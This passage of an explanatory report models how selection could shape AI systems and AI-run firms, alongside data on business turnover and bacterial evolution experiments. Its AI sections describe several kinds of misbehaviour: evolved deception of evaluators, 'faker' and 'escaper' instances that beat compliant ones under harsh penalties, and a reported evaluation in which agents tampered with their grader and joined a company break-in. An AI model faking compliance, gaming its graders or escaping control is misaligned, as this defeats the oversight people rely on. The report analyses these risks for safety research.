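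Only results outside the evaluation can correct the mistake. A lineage that already has the right behavior still grows faster, and Lo and Zhao prove that it eventually takes over. But in this example its advantage is only about 0.5% per generation, so if it starts as one member in 10,000, it needs about 1,800 generations to match the rest in number. With a worse target of 0.50, its advantage would be 2% and it would need about 460 generations. Smaller errors last longer because they slow growth less. If no lineage has the right behavior, nothing in the model corrects the error.

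For example, an owner might score AI-run firms on customer ratings and let them redesign themselves based on their scores. If the firms behaved as in this model, they could be very good at getting high ratings after half a dozen rounds, while competition from firms that simply serve customers well would take hundreds of rounds to have much effect.

### After human control ends

People currently decide which AI systems receive computing power, but that may change. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, also by Lo and Zhao, examines what would happen to behavior that benefits people if people no longer made that decision. The unit in the paper's model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of an AI model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting roughly three months to a year.

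In each generation, an instance either uses some of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all of them to produce more instances. Helping people slows its growth in normal times. But instances of the same lineage share software and infrastructure, so they can all fail together and may then need people to restore them. If people prefer to restore the instances that helped, helping improves an instance's chance of being restored after such a failure.

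The best amount of insurance depends on how common failures are and how much of an instance's resources helping uses. In the simplest case, people always recognize helpful instances, and no instance can recover unless people restore it. In that case, if failures occur in 5% of generations and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, the fastest-growing lineage helps half the time. If people restore instances regardless of whether they helped, selection favors lineages that never help. This holds even if AI systems in general do better when people prosper, because the lineages that never help share that benefit without using any resources to help.

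Human control can keep helpfulness above the level that selection favors. Once control ends, the population moves toward that level, and Lo and Zhao give a lower bound for how long the favored type takes to overtake another:

expected generations to overtake ≥ ln(1/z₀) ÷ difference in growth rates

Here z₀ is the favored type's starting size relative to the other type's. The bound has the same form as the spread formula. In the example above, a lineage that helps half the time gains 1.7% per generation on one that always helps. If it starts a thousandth as large, it needs at least 410 generations on average to catch up. Against a lineage that helps three-quarters of the time, it gains only 0.5% per generation and needs at least 1,360 generations.

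Lo and Zhao also simulate the change. Their populations spend the first 40 generations under human control, with penalties for self-directed behavior and small rewards that favor helpful instances. Lo and Zhao then remove the penalties and rewards. The median time to come close to the favored level of helpfulness ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations across three sets of assumptions. Even at three months per generation, 600 generations would take 150 years.

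This slow decline could easily reassure an observer. Average helpfulness stays at 87% or more in all three cases over the first 50 generations without control, but it eventually falls to 48%, 38% and 20%. The last figure is below the one-third that people are assumed to need to survive in the simulation.

Erosion can also be much faster. If people restore instances indiscriminately and helping reduces reproduction by 5%, a lineage that always helps shrinks by about 5% per generation relative to one that never does. After 50 generations, its size relative to the other lineage is only 8% of what it was. The early signs can be faint here too. If 99% of instances belong to the helpful lineage when control ends, 88% still do after 50 generations, but only 37% do after 100. Waiting for a clear majority of unhelpful instances before responding would therefore account for about 100 generations of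 the response delay.

All these results rest on illustrative parameters. Nobody has a record of how often large groups of AI systems fail together in the way the model requires, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they chose. Selection favored enough helpfulness for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations, and in 99.7% after they made four of the ranges more favorable, so the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

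### Successors by design

Lo and Zhao's populations move along a single scale of ways to divide bets or resources. An AI that designs its own successor, however, could produce something very different from itself. Harris represents this as an endlessly branching tree of programs, in which each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors. People can't control these probabilities, but they decide how much computing power a program's descendants receive, and in the model this allocation is the program's fitness.

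Fitness need not rise in such a population. Harris's simplest example is a single chain in which each program designs exactly one successor, which may be worse than the program that designed it. People have no alternative to choose, so fitness can fall to zero. A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do on average over many generations. A program that performs very well but designs poor successors will lose to a mediocre program that designs good ones. Similarly, an AI-run firm could be very profitable and still be a bad starting point for further firms.

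Harris proves that average fitness approaches the best reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies of the same kind. Locking protects each gain from later mistakes, much as the letters that stay in place do in Arthur's combination lock.

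Neither condition is easy to relax. If programs have only a fixed chance of producing some successor at least as good as themselves, average fitness can go up and down forever. If fitness has no upper limit, failures can remain a large share of the population even with locking, because each much fitter new program may outgrow everything that came before it while most of its own successors are useless.

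An owner of AI-run firms could meet the locking condition by opening some branches from an unaltered version of every design, alongside the redesigned ones. Backup files wouldn't be enough, because locked copies have to keep operating and multiplying. The proof assumes that a program's fitness never changes, but a locked firm could lose customers or fall behind rivals even though its instructions stayed the same. The proof describes what happens over endless generations, and Harris doesn't estimate how many it would take to come close to that result.

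Harris also considers evaluators who can be fooled. Suppose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who allocate resources. If the two parts evolve independently and locking holds, both rise to their highest reachable values. The result depends on that independence, because if deceiving people used up resources that a program needed for its real work, selection would settle on some compromise between the two.

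Harris suggests that allocating resources by objective tests could remove the reward for deceiving human judges, although programs might still find ways to game the tests. Profit would only partly meet this standard. People can read a firm's accounts without judging its character, but the firm can raise its profit by misleading customers.

### Domesticated or feral

Researchers disagree about how much protection human choice provides. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which AI systems reproduce in an open environment and nobody chooses among them. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had made a similar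 distinction in 2025 between domesticated AI and AI that goes feral, as farm animals do when they escape and breed on their own.

The two sides agree that uncontrolled reproduction would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that current AI is fully domesticated. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, keeps or discards its agents mainly by their scores on tests that people chose. Companies, customers and regulators all want obedient systems, so selection should make AI systems more obedient.

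Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had objected in April that the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. They argue that selecting cattle for milk or corn for stalk size has little effect on how easy they are to control, but that people will select AI for intelligence, which closes the intelligence gap that lets people stay in charge. Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them any harder to control. In this view, a drive for self-preservation or dominance has to come from programming or from "thousands of generations of blind selection", not from intelligence itself.

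Boudry gives no calculation to support the claim that selection would need that many rounds. The figure may be reasonable for a complicated drive that has to evolve from nothing, but it is much too high for a behavior that some systems already show. A behavior with a 10% growth advantage can spread from one system in 1,000 to half of them in 72 rounds.

Training can also produce such behaviors without any blind selection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boudry argues that language models appear to deceive largely because they are good at continuing a story, and that developers respond by training this behavior away.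 A break-in at a real company is hard to explain as storytelling, though developers may still be able to train such behavior away.

The April paper also pointed out that control over copying is already divided among many people. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the traditional crops and breeds, and their different tastes made it less likely that every lineage would develop in the same direction. This is a good argument where tastes differ, but owners of AI-run firms would have at least one in common, because nearly all of them would want profit.

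Another objection was that later stages of selection can undo developers' work. A company may train a model to be docile, but platforms may then favor whatever holds users' attention or gets past filters, and attackers may favor whatever is best at attacking. Boudry accepts this but attributes the harm to human intentions, as with cigarettes that tobacco companies design to be addictive. This distinction matters for deciding who is responsible but doesn't change the number of rounds of selection, which depends only on how many more copies the harmful version leaves than other versions.

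Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. Imperfect attempts to destroy them would then favor the ones best at escaping, just as widespread use of antibiotics favors resistant bacteria. The two sides also agree on this mechanism, but Boudry expects a long contest without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which defenders have kept up for decades. The comparison holds only if defenders can recognize each new threat before it has spread too far.

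*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behavior, and behavioral tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems made unauthorized copies by exploiting security flaws. The paper accepts that evolution did not produce these abilities, but warns that they would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

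Their other main argument is that governments should take precautions against the worst possibilities that experts consider realistic, because experts disagree and the worst outcome is the collapse of human society. This argument does not establish how many generations away the danger is. In a letter published the same month, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its ability to evolve.

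AI-run firms show why such thresholds are hard to set. An owner who reviews every firm before copying it is clearly acting as a breeder. If a firm is allowed to open new branches with its own profits without approval, the arrangement is partway to an ecosystem. Banks, courts and customers could still stop the firm from growing, but nobody would decide which of its traits to pass on.

### When people choose what to copy

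Even if people approve every copy, the number of rounds can matter a great deal, depending on whether they choose copies by the trait they care about or by something else.

Suppose owners copy the most profitable fifth of their firms each round, paying no attention to honesty, and that a firm's willingness to mislead customers correlates weakly (0.1) with its profit. The firms they choose will then be 0.14 standard deviations more willing to mislead than the average firm. If copies keep 30% of that difference, the population shifts by 0.042 standard deviations per round. Nobody would notice this in a single round, but after 24 rounds the owners would have bred firms a full standard deviation more willing to mislead, though none of them wanted dishonest firms. This assumes that copying keeps supplying new variation.

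Inspection can stop the trend if it catches enough of the misleading firms. Suppose a misleading design would leave 10% more copies than an honest one, but inspectors catch some of the firms that use it and prevent them from copying. Catching one in eleven cancels the advantage exactly. If inspectors catch only one in twenty, the design still spreads from one firm in 1,000 to half of all firms, but this takes 157 rounds instead of the 72 it would take without inspection. If they catch one in five, the design declines from half of all firms to one in 1,000 in 54 rounds. Fast rounds can therefore also speed the decline of a misleading design, provided that inspection keeps pace with the copying.

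Harsher penalties aren't always better, because they also increase the reward for fooling the inspectors. Lo and Zhao show this in a model with four types of AI instance. Compliant ones help people, self-directed ones don't, fakers give up some growth to look helpful, and escapers give up some growth to reproduce outside human control. People reduce the growth of any instance they judge to be self-directed, and they misjudge 10% of the compliant and self-directed instances. In their numerical example, helping reduces an instance's growth by 10%, faking by 15% and escaping by 20%.

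| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faker | Escaper | Fastest-growing type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Faker |

(The figures give each type's growth relative to a self-directed instance that faces no penalty.)

Compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't outweigh what instances lose by helping. A stronger one favors fakers, because inspectors sometimes penalize compliant instances by mistake but never penalize fakers. With a 90% penalty, fakers outgrow compliant instances by 3.8% per generation, and by the spread formula they would go from one in 1,000 to half of the two types combined in about 186 generations. Over a shorter period, people might never encounter the problem. More accurate inspectors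 would widen the safe range.

Requiring people to approve every copy also sets a minimum generation time. If approval takes a week, a firm that could copy itself in an afternoon still needs at least a week per generation. Owners who want faster copying could remove this limit by letting software approve copies under a fixed rule. Any error in the rule would then affect every round of selection, and the rounds would come much faster.

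### From AI systems to whole firms

All these models describe AI systems. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a generation is a cycle of improving a model or agent. Harris follows individual programs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* measures its population in computing power and leaves out the human organizations that build and deploy AI. The models could apply fairly directly to the software inside an AI-run firm, but a model of the firm itself would need several additions.

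Owners can't copy some parts of a firm, such as suppliers' goodwill. The learning model can represent this loss because its learning rate combines how much a generation learns with how much it passes on. If a firm closes 10% of the gap in a generation but its copies inherit only half of that improvement, the effective rate is 5%. The population then needs about 45 generations to cut its growth regret to 1%, instead of 22.

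Lo and Zhao's learning model leaves out competition for customers too, so the thousandth shop with the right stock does as well as the first. Harris's model also rules out merging designs or borrowing parts of earlier ones, which owners of firms would do routinely.

Many firms could fail on the same day if they all relied on one provider of AI models, like the lineages whose instances fail together. Banks and customers might then decide which firms recover, and selection would favor whatever they rewarded. A single update from the provider could also change the behavior of all these firms overnight, without any selection among them.

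A firm may also act more uniformly than a lineage of separate instances. In one version of Lo and Zhao's model, all instances of a lineage take the same action in each generation. The lineage can then no longer spread its risk by having some instances help while others don't, and selection favors either full helpfulness or none. A firm whose AI applies one policy to every customer would be closer to this version, so a population of such firms might change more abruptly than in the main model, where helpfulness erodes gradually.

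Making evaluation more realistic would probably change the search model's results most. The model's evaluator compares variants instantly and without error. That is possible for a program with a reliable test, but not for a firm, because a firm's results take time and depend partly on luck. A search among firms might therefore need considerably more than 6.2 generations, and each generation would take longer.

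## Turnover and selection among human firms

Governments have counted the openings and closures of human businesses for decades. These figures measure turnover well, but they don't directly measure generation time because they don't record which businesses are copies of others.

### How many businesses open and close

In the United States, 1.28 million private workplaces (13.7% of all workplaces) opened in the year to June 2025 and 1.21 million (12.9%) closed for good, according to quarterly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). The quarterly opening rate peaked at 4.3% in late 2021 and was 3.4% in the first quarter of 2026.

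These figures count establishments, which are usually single locations, rather than firms. A chain that shuts 50 branches counts as 50 closures even if the firm survives. New establishments are also small. Those that opened in the year to June 2025 had only 2.9% of private-sector jobs, so turnover is about a fifth as high when measured by jobs. Grimoldby (2026) reports in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* that US establishments that opened before March 1993 made up 14% of the total in March 2025 but employed 38% of the workers.

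The Census Bureau's annual series gives lower rates than the quarterly data. The Congressional Research Service's *Is U.S. Entrepreneurship Declining?* puts the annual entry rate at 11.6% in 2022, down from 15.1% in 1978, while the exit rate stayed fairly level. The quarterly rates for 2022 add up to 15.7%. Part of the gap is probably because an annual count misses places that open and close between counts. If AI-run firms lasted only weeks, an annual count would miss most of them.

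The quarterly series has a different limitation, because it includes a business only once it has employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out 2.4 million establishments that have none, and it would also leave out a firm whose only workers were AI agents. Closure figures are published late, because the Bureau waits three more quarters to confirm that a closure is permanent. Its October 2026 release gave closures only up to June 2025, 16 months earlier, which is enough time for 16 rounds of selection among firms that go through one each month.

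Britain counts registered businesses rather than workplaces, and the rates at which they open and close are similar. The Office for National Statistics recorded 317,000 business births in 2024, or 11.1% of active businesses, and 280,000 deaths, or 9.8%. In 2025 there were 326,000 births and 271,000 deaths, and Business Quarter reports that the closure rate was the lowest since 2006. About 70% of the businesses born in 2024 had at most one employee, so copying such a business would mostly mean copying a person.

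Registration practices can also inflate measured turnover. Of the businesses registered in the West Midlands in 2019, 30.6% survived five years, the lowest share of any British region. The Office for National Statistics attributes this largely to a wave of companies registered at the same addresses. Many of these companies disappeared within two years. AI agents that could fill in registration forms might produce many such waves, and the resulting turnover would be poor evidence about selection.

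### Survival by age

Of the US establishments that opened in March 2013, 79.6% were still operating after one year, 50.6% after five and 34.7% after ten, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Five-year survival was about the same for later groups. Axios (2025) gives a rate of 51.6% for businesses that opened in the year to March 2019. LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year* has the newest figure, 51.4% for businesses that opened in the following year, even though they started just before or during the first weeks of the pandemic. The rate for British businesses born in 2019 was lower, at 38.4%, but the comparison is rough because the two countries count different things.

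The risk of closing falls with age. In the 2013 group, 20.4% closed in their first year, but only 7.7% of those that reached their ninth birthday closed before their tenth. A group that opened in March 1994 was down to 18% of its original number by 2017 and was then losing about 4% a year.

Selection could produce this pattern without any business improving. Suppose half of all new businesses have a 30% risk of closing each year and the other half have a 5% risk. The average risk is 17.5% in the first year. By the eleventh year, nearly all the higher-risk businesses have closed, and the average is 6%. But the same pattern would appear if all businesses started out equal and became safer as they gained experience and customers, and closure data alone make the two explanations hard to separate. Data on the size of survivors have the same problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent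 of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) gives an average of 9.1 employees per surviving establishment in 1995 and 22.7 in 2017. Some of that increase may be growth, and some may come from the smallest establishments closing.

Many closures also have little to do with how well a business is run. Of the mining, oil and gas establishments that opened in March 2013, 65.9% were still operating two years later. Only 50.6% were still operating a year after that, during a slump in oil prices that closed well-run drilling sites along with badly run ones.

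Early turnover is highest in the industries closest to what AI-run firms might do. LendingTree finds that 28.4% of new businesses in the information industry close within a year, compared with 14.7% of hotels and restaurants. Its chief consumer finance analyst, Matt Schulz, attributes the high rate to crowding, since information businesses are cheap to start. Even so, 30% of information businesses survive for ten years.

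### The lifespans of listed companies

Large companies live longer than the average workplace and usually disappear for different reasons. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied 26,561 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database, which may be long after its founding, and as dead when it stopped reporting.

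Many companies were still alive when the data ended, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out gives a half-life (the time it takes for half of a group to disappear) of 7 years, which is too short. Daepp and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which also counts the years that living companies have already survived, and estimated half-lives of 10.5 to 11.9 years. Very few companies in the database died before 1975, which suggests that some early failures are missing, but repeating the analysis on later years alone changed the half-lives by less than two years.

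The risk of disappearing was roughly the same at every age, about 6% a year, whereas many new workplaces close early. Companies have usually survived for some time before they reach the stock market, and selling shares gives them money to keep operating.

Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of these deaths, while bankruptcy accounted for only 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Another 28% were labelled "other", which may include some failures. If it doesn't, only about one listed company in 210 goes bankrupt or into liquidation each year.

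Mergers can affect selection in very different ways. The buyer may close the company it bought, leave it alone as a division, or spread its methods through a much larger organization. In the last case, the company counts as dead just as its traits begin to spread. To measure selection with these death rates, researchers would have to find out what happened to each acquired company's methods after the sale.

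A constant risk also can't be right for the oldest firms. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at a constant risk of 10% a year, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet *On the Mortality of Companies* finds lifespans from 13 years to 259, for a brewery, among 53 companies that dropped out of London's FTSE 100 index between 1984 and 2021.

### From exit rates to generation times

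Generation time depends on when owners copy a business, so the exit rate alone does not determine it. If 12.9% of workplaces close each year, a workplace would last 7.8 years on average (one divided by the exit rate), but the generation time could be very different.

Suppose owners copy every surviving workplace once, when it reaches a certain age. The table uses the survival rates of the 2013 group.

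| Age at copying | Survivors per 100 opened | Copies per survivor needed to replace the 100 | Generations in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 2 years | 69 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 5 years | 51 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 years | 35 | 2.9 | 1 |

If owners instead picked workplaces to copy at random, the generation time would equal the average age of operating workplaces. Grimoldby's figures for Oregon imply an average age of roughly 13 years, even if every workplace opened before March 1993 is counted as only 32 years old. This is well above the 7.8 years from the simple division because a minority of old workplaces raises the average.

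In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky proposes a measure that avoids choosing an age by adding up the fraction of the population that is new each year. By this measure, US workplaces would complete a generation about every 7 years, or every 34 years if workplaces are weighted by number of jobs. The measure still treats every new workplace as the offspring of an older one.

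The histories of well-known chains are a better guide to how soon copying can start. Sam Walton opened the first Walmart in 1962 and the second in 1964. The first Subway opened in 1965 and the second a year later, but the company sold no franchises until 1974. The McDonald brothers introduced their assembly-line kitchen in 1948, and the first franchised restaurant built around it opened in 1953. These first copies took one to five years, which the owners spent proving that the business worked, finding sites and raising money.

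Generation times vary more among spin-offs, which are companies founded by people who left an older one. Eight researchers left Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in 1957, less than two years after it opened, to start Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them left Fairchild 11 years later and founded Intel. Founders may also deliberately make a spin-off different from its parent. The eight who started Fairchild took their technical knowledge with them, but they had left because they couldn't stand William Shockley's management, and they didn't want to copy it.

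All of these companies are famous because they succeeded, and an ordinary restaurant is never copied. The time to the first copy is also shorter than the generation time, which is an average over all copies. For human businesses that do get copied, a generation plausibly takes from a few years to more than a decade. A five-year transition would therefore allow at most two rounds of selection, and often less than one.

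### How much selection achieves in a year

Economists have measured what the replacement of worse businesses by better ones does for productivity. They split an industry's productivity growth into parts:

growth = within + between + cross + net entry

The "within" part is productivity growth inside surviving businesses, weighted by their original market shares. The "between" part comes from market share moving toward businesses that were already more productive, and the "cross" part from share moving toward those whose productivity is rising. Net entry is the gain from new businesses being more productive than the ones that closed.

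For example, if two factories each make half of an industry's output and have productivities of 100 and 120, the average is 110. Ten years later, the weaker factory hasn't changed, while the stronger one has reached 130 and makes 70% of the output, so the average is 121. Of the 11-point gain, improvement within the factories contributes 5 points, the shift of output to the stronger factory contributes 4, and the cross part contributes 2.

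In the best-known study of this kind, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2001) compared US manufacturing plants in the censuses of 1977 and 1987. Productivity, measured as output relative to labor, capital and materials combined, rose by about 10% over the decade. Improvement within plants accounted for 48% of the growth, the between part for −8%, the cross part for 34% and net entry for 26%. These shares depend on the method. When Foster and colleagues used each plant's average market share over the decade, which removes the cross part, the share from improvement within plants rose to 65% and the between part to 10%, while net entry barely changed, at 25%.

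Everything except improvement within plants could count as selection, although the cross part mixes selection with that improvement. On that reading, selection raised manufacturing productivity by 0.2% to 0.5% a year, or 1% to 3% per round if the generation time is five years.

In US retail, by contrast, the same three economists found in a 2006 study that net entry accounted for virtually all the growth in output per worker between 1987 and 1997. Much of that growth came from national chains opening new stores while less productive independent shops closed. Because a chain builds its new stores on a common template, retail comes closer to selection with copying than any other large part of the human economy.

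Selection has a smaller role in more recent work on the whole economy. Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2019) used job records for all private US businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They concluded that most growth came from existing firms, and that firms contributed more to growth by improving their own products than by displacing other firms' products. They inferred innovation from patterns of job creation and loss, so their results depend more on a model than those of the earlier studies do.

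None of these studies can show inheritance, because the split is the same whether the owners of new shops copied the best survivors or worked everything out themselves. Even a chain store's productivity may come from the company's warehouses and bargaining power rather than from anything in the store that a copy could reproduce.

The manufacturing study also measured each plant's output by its sales, adjusted for industry-wide prices, so a plant that charged unusually high prices looked unusually productive. A similar study of AI-run firms could count an increase in misleading sales practices as productivity growth.

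### Can corporations evolve?

Yudkowsky argues that selection among corporations can't build complex new traits, and these figures fit his argument fairly well. He accepts that incompetent corporations go bust, which leaves more competent ones to observe, but the same is true of stars. If an accident makes one star burn longer than another, an astronomer is more likely to see it. Later stars don't inherit the accident, though, so we shouldn't expect stars to develop complex internal machinery for burning longer.

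According to *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, complex adaptation requires things that replicate and that differ widely in both their traits and their rates of reproduction. The traits must stay linked to reproduction and pass accurately down many generations. A large part of the population must be newly born at any time, and these conditions must hold for many rounds. Corporations don't pass on their traits accurately enough, because much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied. They also haven't had enough time. Yudkowsky estimates that even if corporations had copied themselves perfectly, they would be at most ten generations into their history, at a stage comparable to the earliest chemistry of life.

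Closures also supply very little information. Keeping one unit in k supplies at most log₂ k bits, so closing 12.9% of workplaces a year supplies at most 0.2 bits, even if every workplace that closes has the worse design. At that rate, a design that needed 40 bits would take 200 years. Bankruptcies and liquidations of listed companies supply less than 0.01 bits a year.

The strongest reply predates Yudkowsky's essay. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, argues that routines play the part of genes in an economy. A firm can multiply its routines without having offspring. When it builds a second plant or hires more people to work in the same way, more of the industry's output follows its routines. Less profitable firms search for better routines, often by imitating others, so deliberate improvements are also passed on.

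This shows that counting the new firms that each firm produces is the wrong way to measure evolution among human firms. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay made the same point. One noted that companies constantly pass on employees, documents, methods and software. Another cited the economist Eric Beinhocker's view that selection acts on business plans.

But changing the unit doesn't remove the problems of speed and accuracy. The Office for National Statistics classes a British firm as high-growth if its workforce grows by more than 20% a year for three years, and only 4.9% of firms with ten or more employees qualify. In an industry of constant size, a firm growing 20% a year would take almost 13 years to go from 1% of the jobs to 10%.

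Nelson and Winter also recognized that copying is difficult. A firm that copies its own routine can consult a working example, while a rival has to guess at whatever it can't see from outside. Much of a routine consists of skills that people can't fully put into words, and it depends on an unspoken truce among staff about who does what. According to one of Yudkowsky's readers, for example, few American manufacturers adopted the statistical quality control that W. Edwards Deming promoted, despite decades of effort from the 1930s to the 1980s.

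Nelson and Winter's account therefore supports the view that selection acts among existing routines, while people supply most of the improvements. It gives no reason to expect hundreds of rounds of accurate copying. Yudkowsky seems right on the narrower point that blind selection could not build complicated new traits in human corporations.

### When a firm is mostly software

Yudkowsky's objection about inheritance would weaken most. An owner can copy an AI chief executive, and the instructions, records and working habits of an entire team of agents, without putting any of them into words. The truce among staff would be unnecessary, or would be part of the files. A rival without access to those files would still have to guess, so accurate copying would mainly happen among firms with the same owner, or after a leak or sale. Firms would pass on anything missing from the files no better than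 they do now.

The objection about time would weaken too, but how much would depend on how long it takes to found an AI-run firm and see whether it succeeds. Ten generations of human corporations took centuries, whereas ten generations of AI-run firms would take less than a year at one round a month. But customers would limit how many copies could succeed, so new firms could become rare again once a market was full.

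Yudkowsky's condition about variation might become harder to meet. The essay discusses a proposal to encrypt the building instructions of self-copying machines so that changing a single bit would scramble them all. A faulty copy would then fail instead of passing on a slightly different design. One reader suggested that a simple check for accidental changes might work as well. Owners of AI-run firms could easily run such a check on every copy, which would prevent accidental changes to the files from accumulating.

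It wouldn't catch errors that spread outside the protected instructions. Yudkowsky compares these to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in the genes. In an AI-run firm, the equivalent might be a false note in the agents' shared memory. If one agent recorded that customers never read the refund terms, every copy of the firm that started with that memory would inherit the note, even though its official instructions matched the original's. Yudkowsky doubts that such errors would often help a machine reproduce. That doubt is less convincing for firms, because a note like this could easily raise profits.

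Yudkowsky's point that intelligent design outpaces selection still holds for software, since agents could devise improvements even faster than people do. Selection would then mostly determine which designs became common, as it does when a retail chain replaces independent shops.

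## Selection experiments with microbes and animal groups

Biologists have watched bacteria go through more than 82,000 generations, far more than the hundred that nobody has yet observed in human firms. They have also selected whole groups of animals and yeast cells, copying some groups and discarding others, much as an owner might do with AI-run firms. Some of these populations changed a great deal within ten rounds of selection, but the bacteria took 31,000 generations to develop one new ability.

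### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, each in its own flask of weak sugar solution. Every population grew from a single cell of the same strain, so selection could act only on new mutations. Nearly every day since, someone has moved 0.1 milliliters from each flask into 9.9 milliliters of fresh solution. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the sugar runs out, which takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), or 6.6 generations a day.

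Lenski's *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* puts each population at about 500 million cells at the end of the day, of which 1%, or about 5 million, go into the next flask. Every cell has the same chance of being transferred, regardless of its fitness. Selection happens between transfers, when cells that start growing sooner or divide faster come to make up more of the population.

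The experiment had reached 75,000 generations when it moved to Texas in 2022, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). Barrick's *Return of the coli* (2025) reports that it restarted in Michigan at 82,000 generations on September 10, 2025. At the usual pace and without interruptions, it would reach about 85,000 in early December 2026.

The lab freezes samples every 500 generations, and the cells revive when they thaw. Researchers can therefore put bacteria from different years into one flask and let them compete. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates during this competition. A fitness of 1.13 means the evolved bacteria double 1.13 times while their ancestor doubles once.

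If t is the number of generations, a simple curve fits the average of the populations well:

fitness = (1 + 0.00515 · t)^0.095

It gives 1.13 after 500 generations, 1.26 after 2,000, 1.46 after 10,000 and 1.72 after 60,000. The first 13% gain takes eleven weeks. *Reducing the ionizing radiation background does not significantly affect the evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that a separate team repeated the procedure for 500 generations and got similar gains of 12% and 9% under two sets of conditions.

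Later gains are much slower. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 1,100 contests with nine of the populations. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, about a hundredth of the early pace per generation. The curve above, fitted to earlier data, predicted 3.9%, while a curve that levels off at a maximum predicted 1.3%. The bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations in an unchanging environment, but extending the first year's pace in a straight line would have badly overestimated the total gain.

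Some populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and their fitness rose faster for a while. Less accurate copying can therefore help selection by supplying more variation, as long as the errors don't destroy the gains.

The early gains come in steps, each time a mutation with a large effect takes over a flask. Lenski estimates about 3.7 such takeovers per population in the first 2,000 generations, or one every 540. The spread itself can be quicker. The spread formula gives about 160 generations for a mutation with a 10% growth advantage to go from one cell in 5 million to half the population. Much of the remaining time goes to waiting for a good mutation that survives the bottleneck, and to competition among good mutations that arise in different cells.

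Higher fitness in these contests doesn't mean the bacteria do better on their own. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows in a separate flask, partly because the evolved cells are larger. Similarly, a design for an AI-run firm could displace every other design without serving more customers than they did.

### The late arrival of citrate use

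The sugar solution also contains a lot of citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so a cell that evolved the ability would have a large food supply to itself. Lenski wondered at the start whether all twelve populations would soon evolve it or none ever would. One population evolved it shortly before generation 31,500, about 15 years into the experiment. None of the others had by generation 75,000.

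Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, explains that the first citrate users were weak, and that stronger ones multiplied only after generation 33,000. On January 25, 2003, a lab member saw that one flask was unusually cloudy. Contamination had caused every earlier case of this kind, so the lab assumed it had happened again, discarded the population, and later restarted it from a frozen sample. No one tested for citrate use until the cloudiness returned in April. Although the lab checked the flasks every day, the ability had existed for roughly 1,500 generations, or more than seven months of daily transfers, before it had a visible effect.

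Blount tested two explanations for the long wait. Citrate use might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or other mutations might have had to come first. If the second explanation was right, later bacteria should evolve the ability more readily than early ones. Blount revived frozen bacteria from different periods and let them evolve again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Later bacteria produced them significantly more often, though still very rarely.

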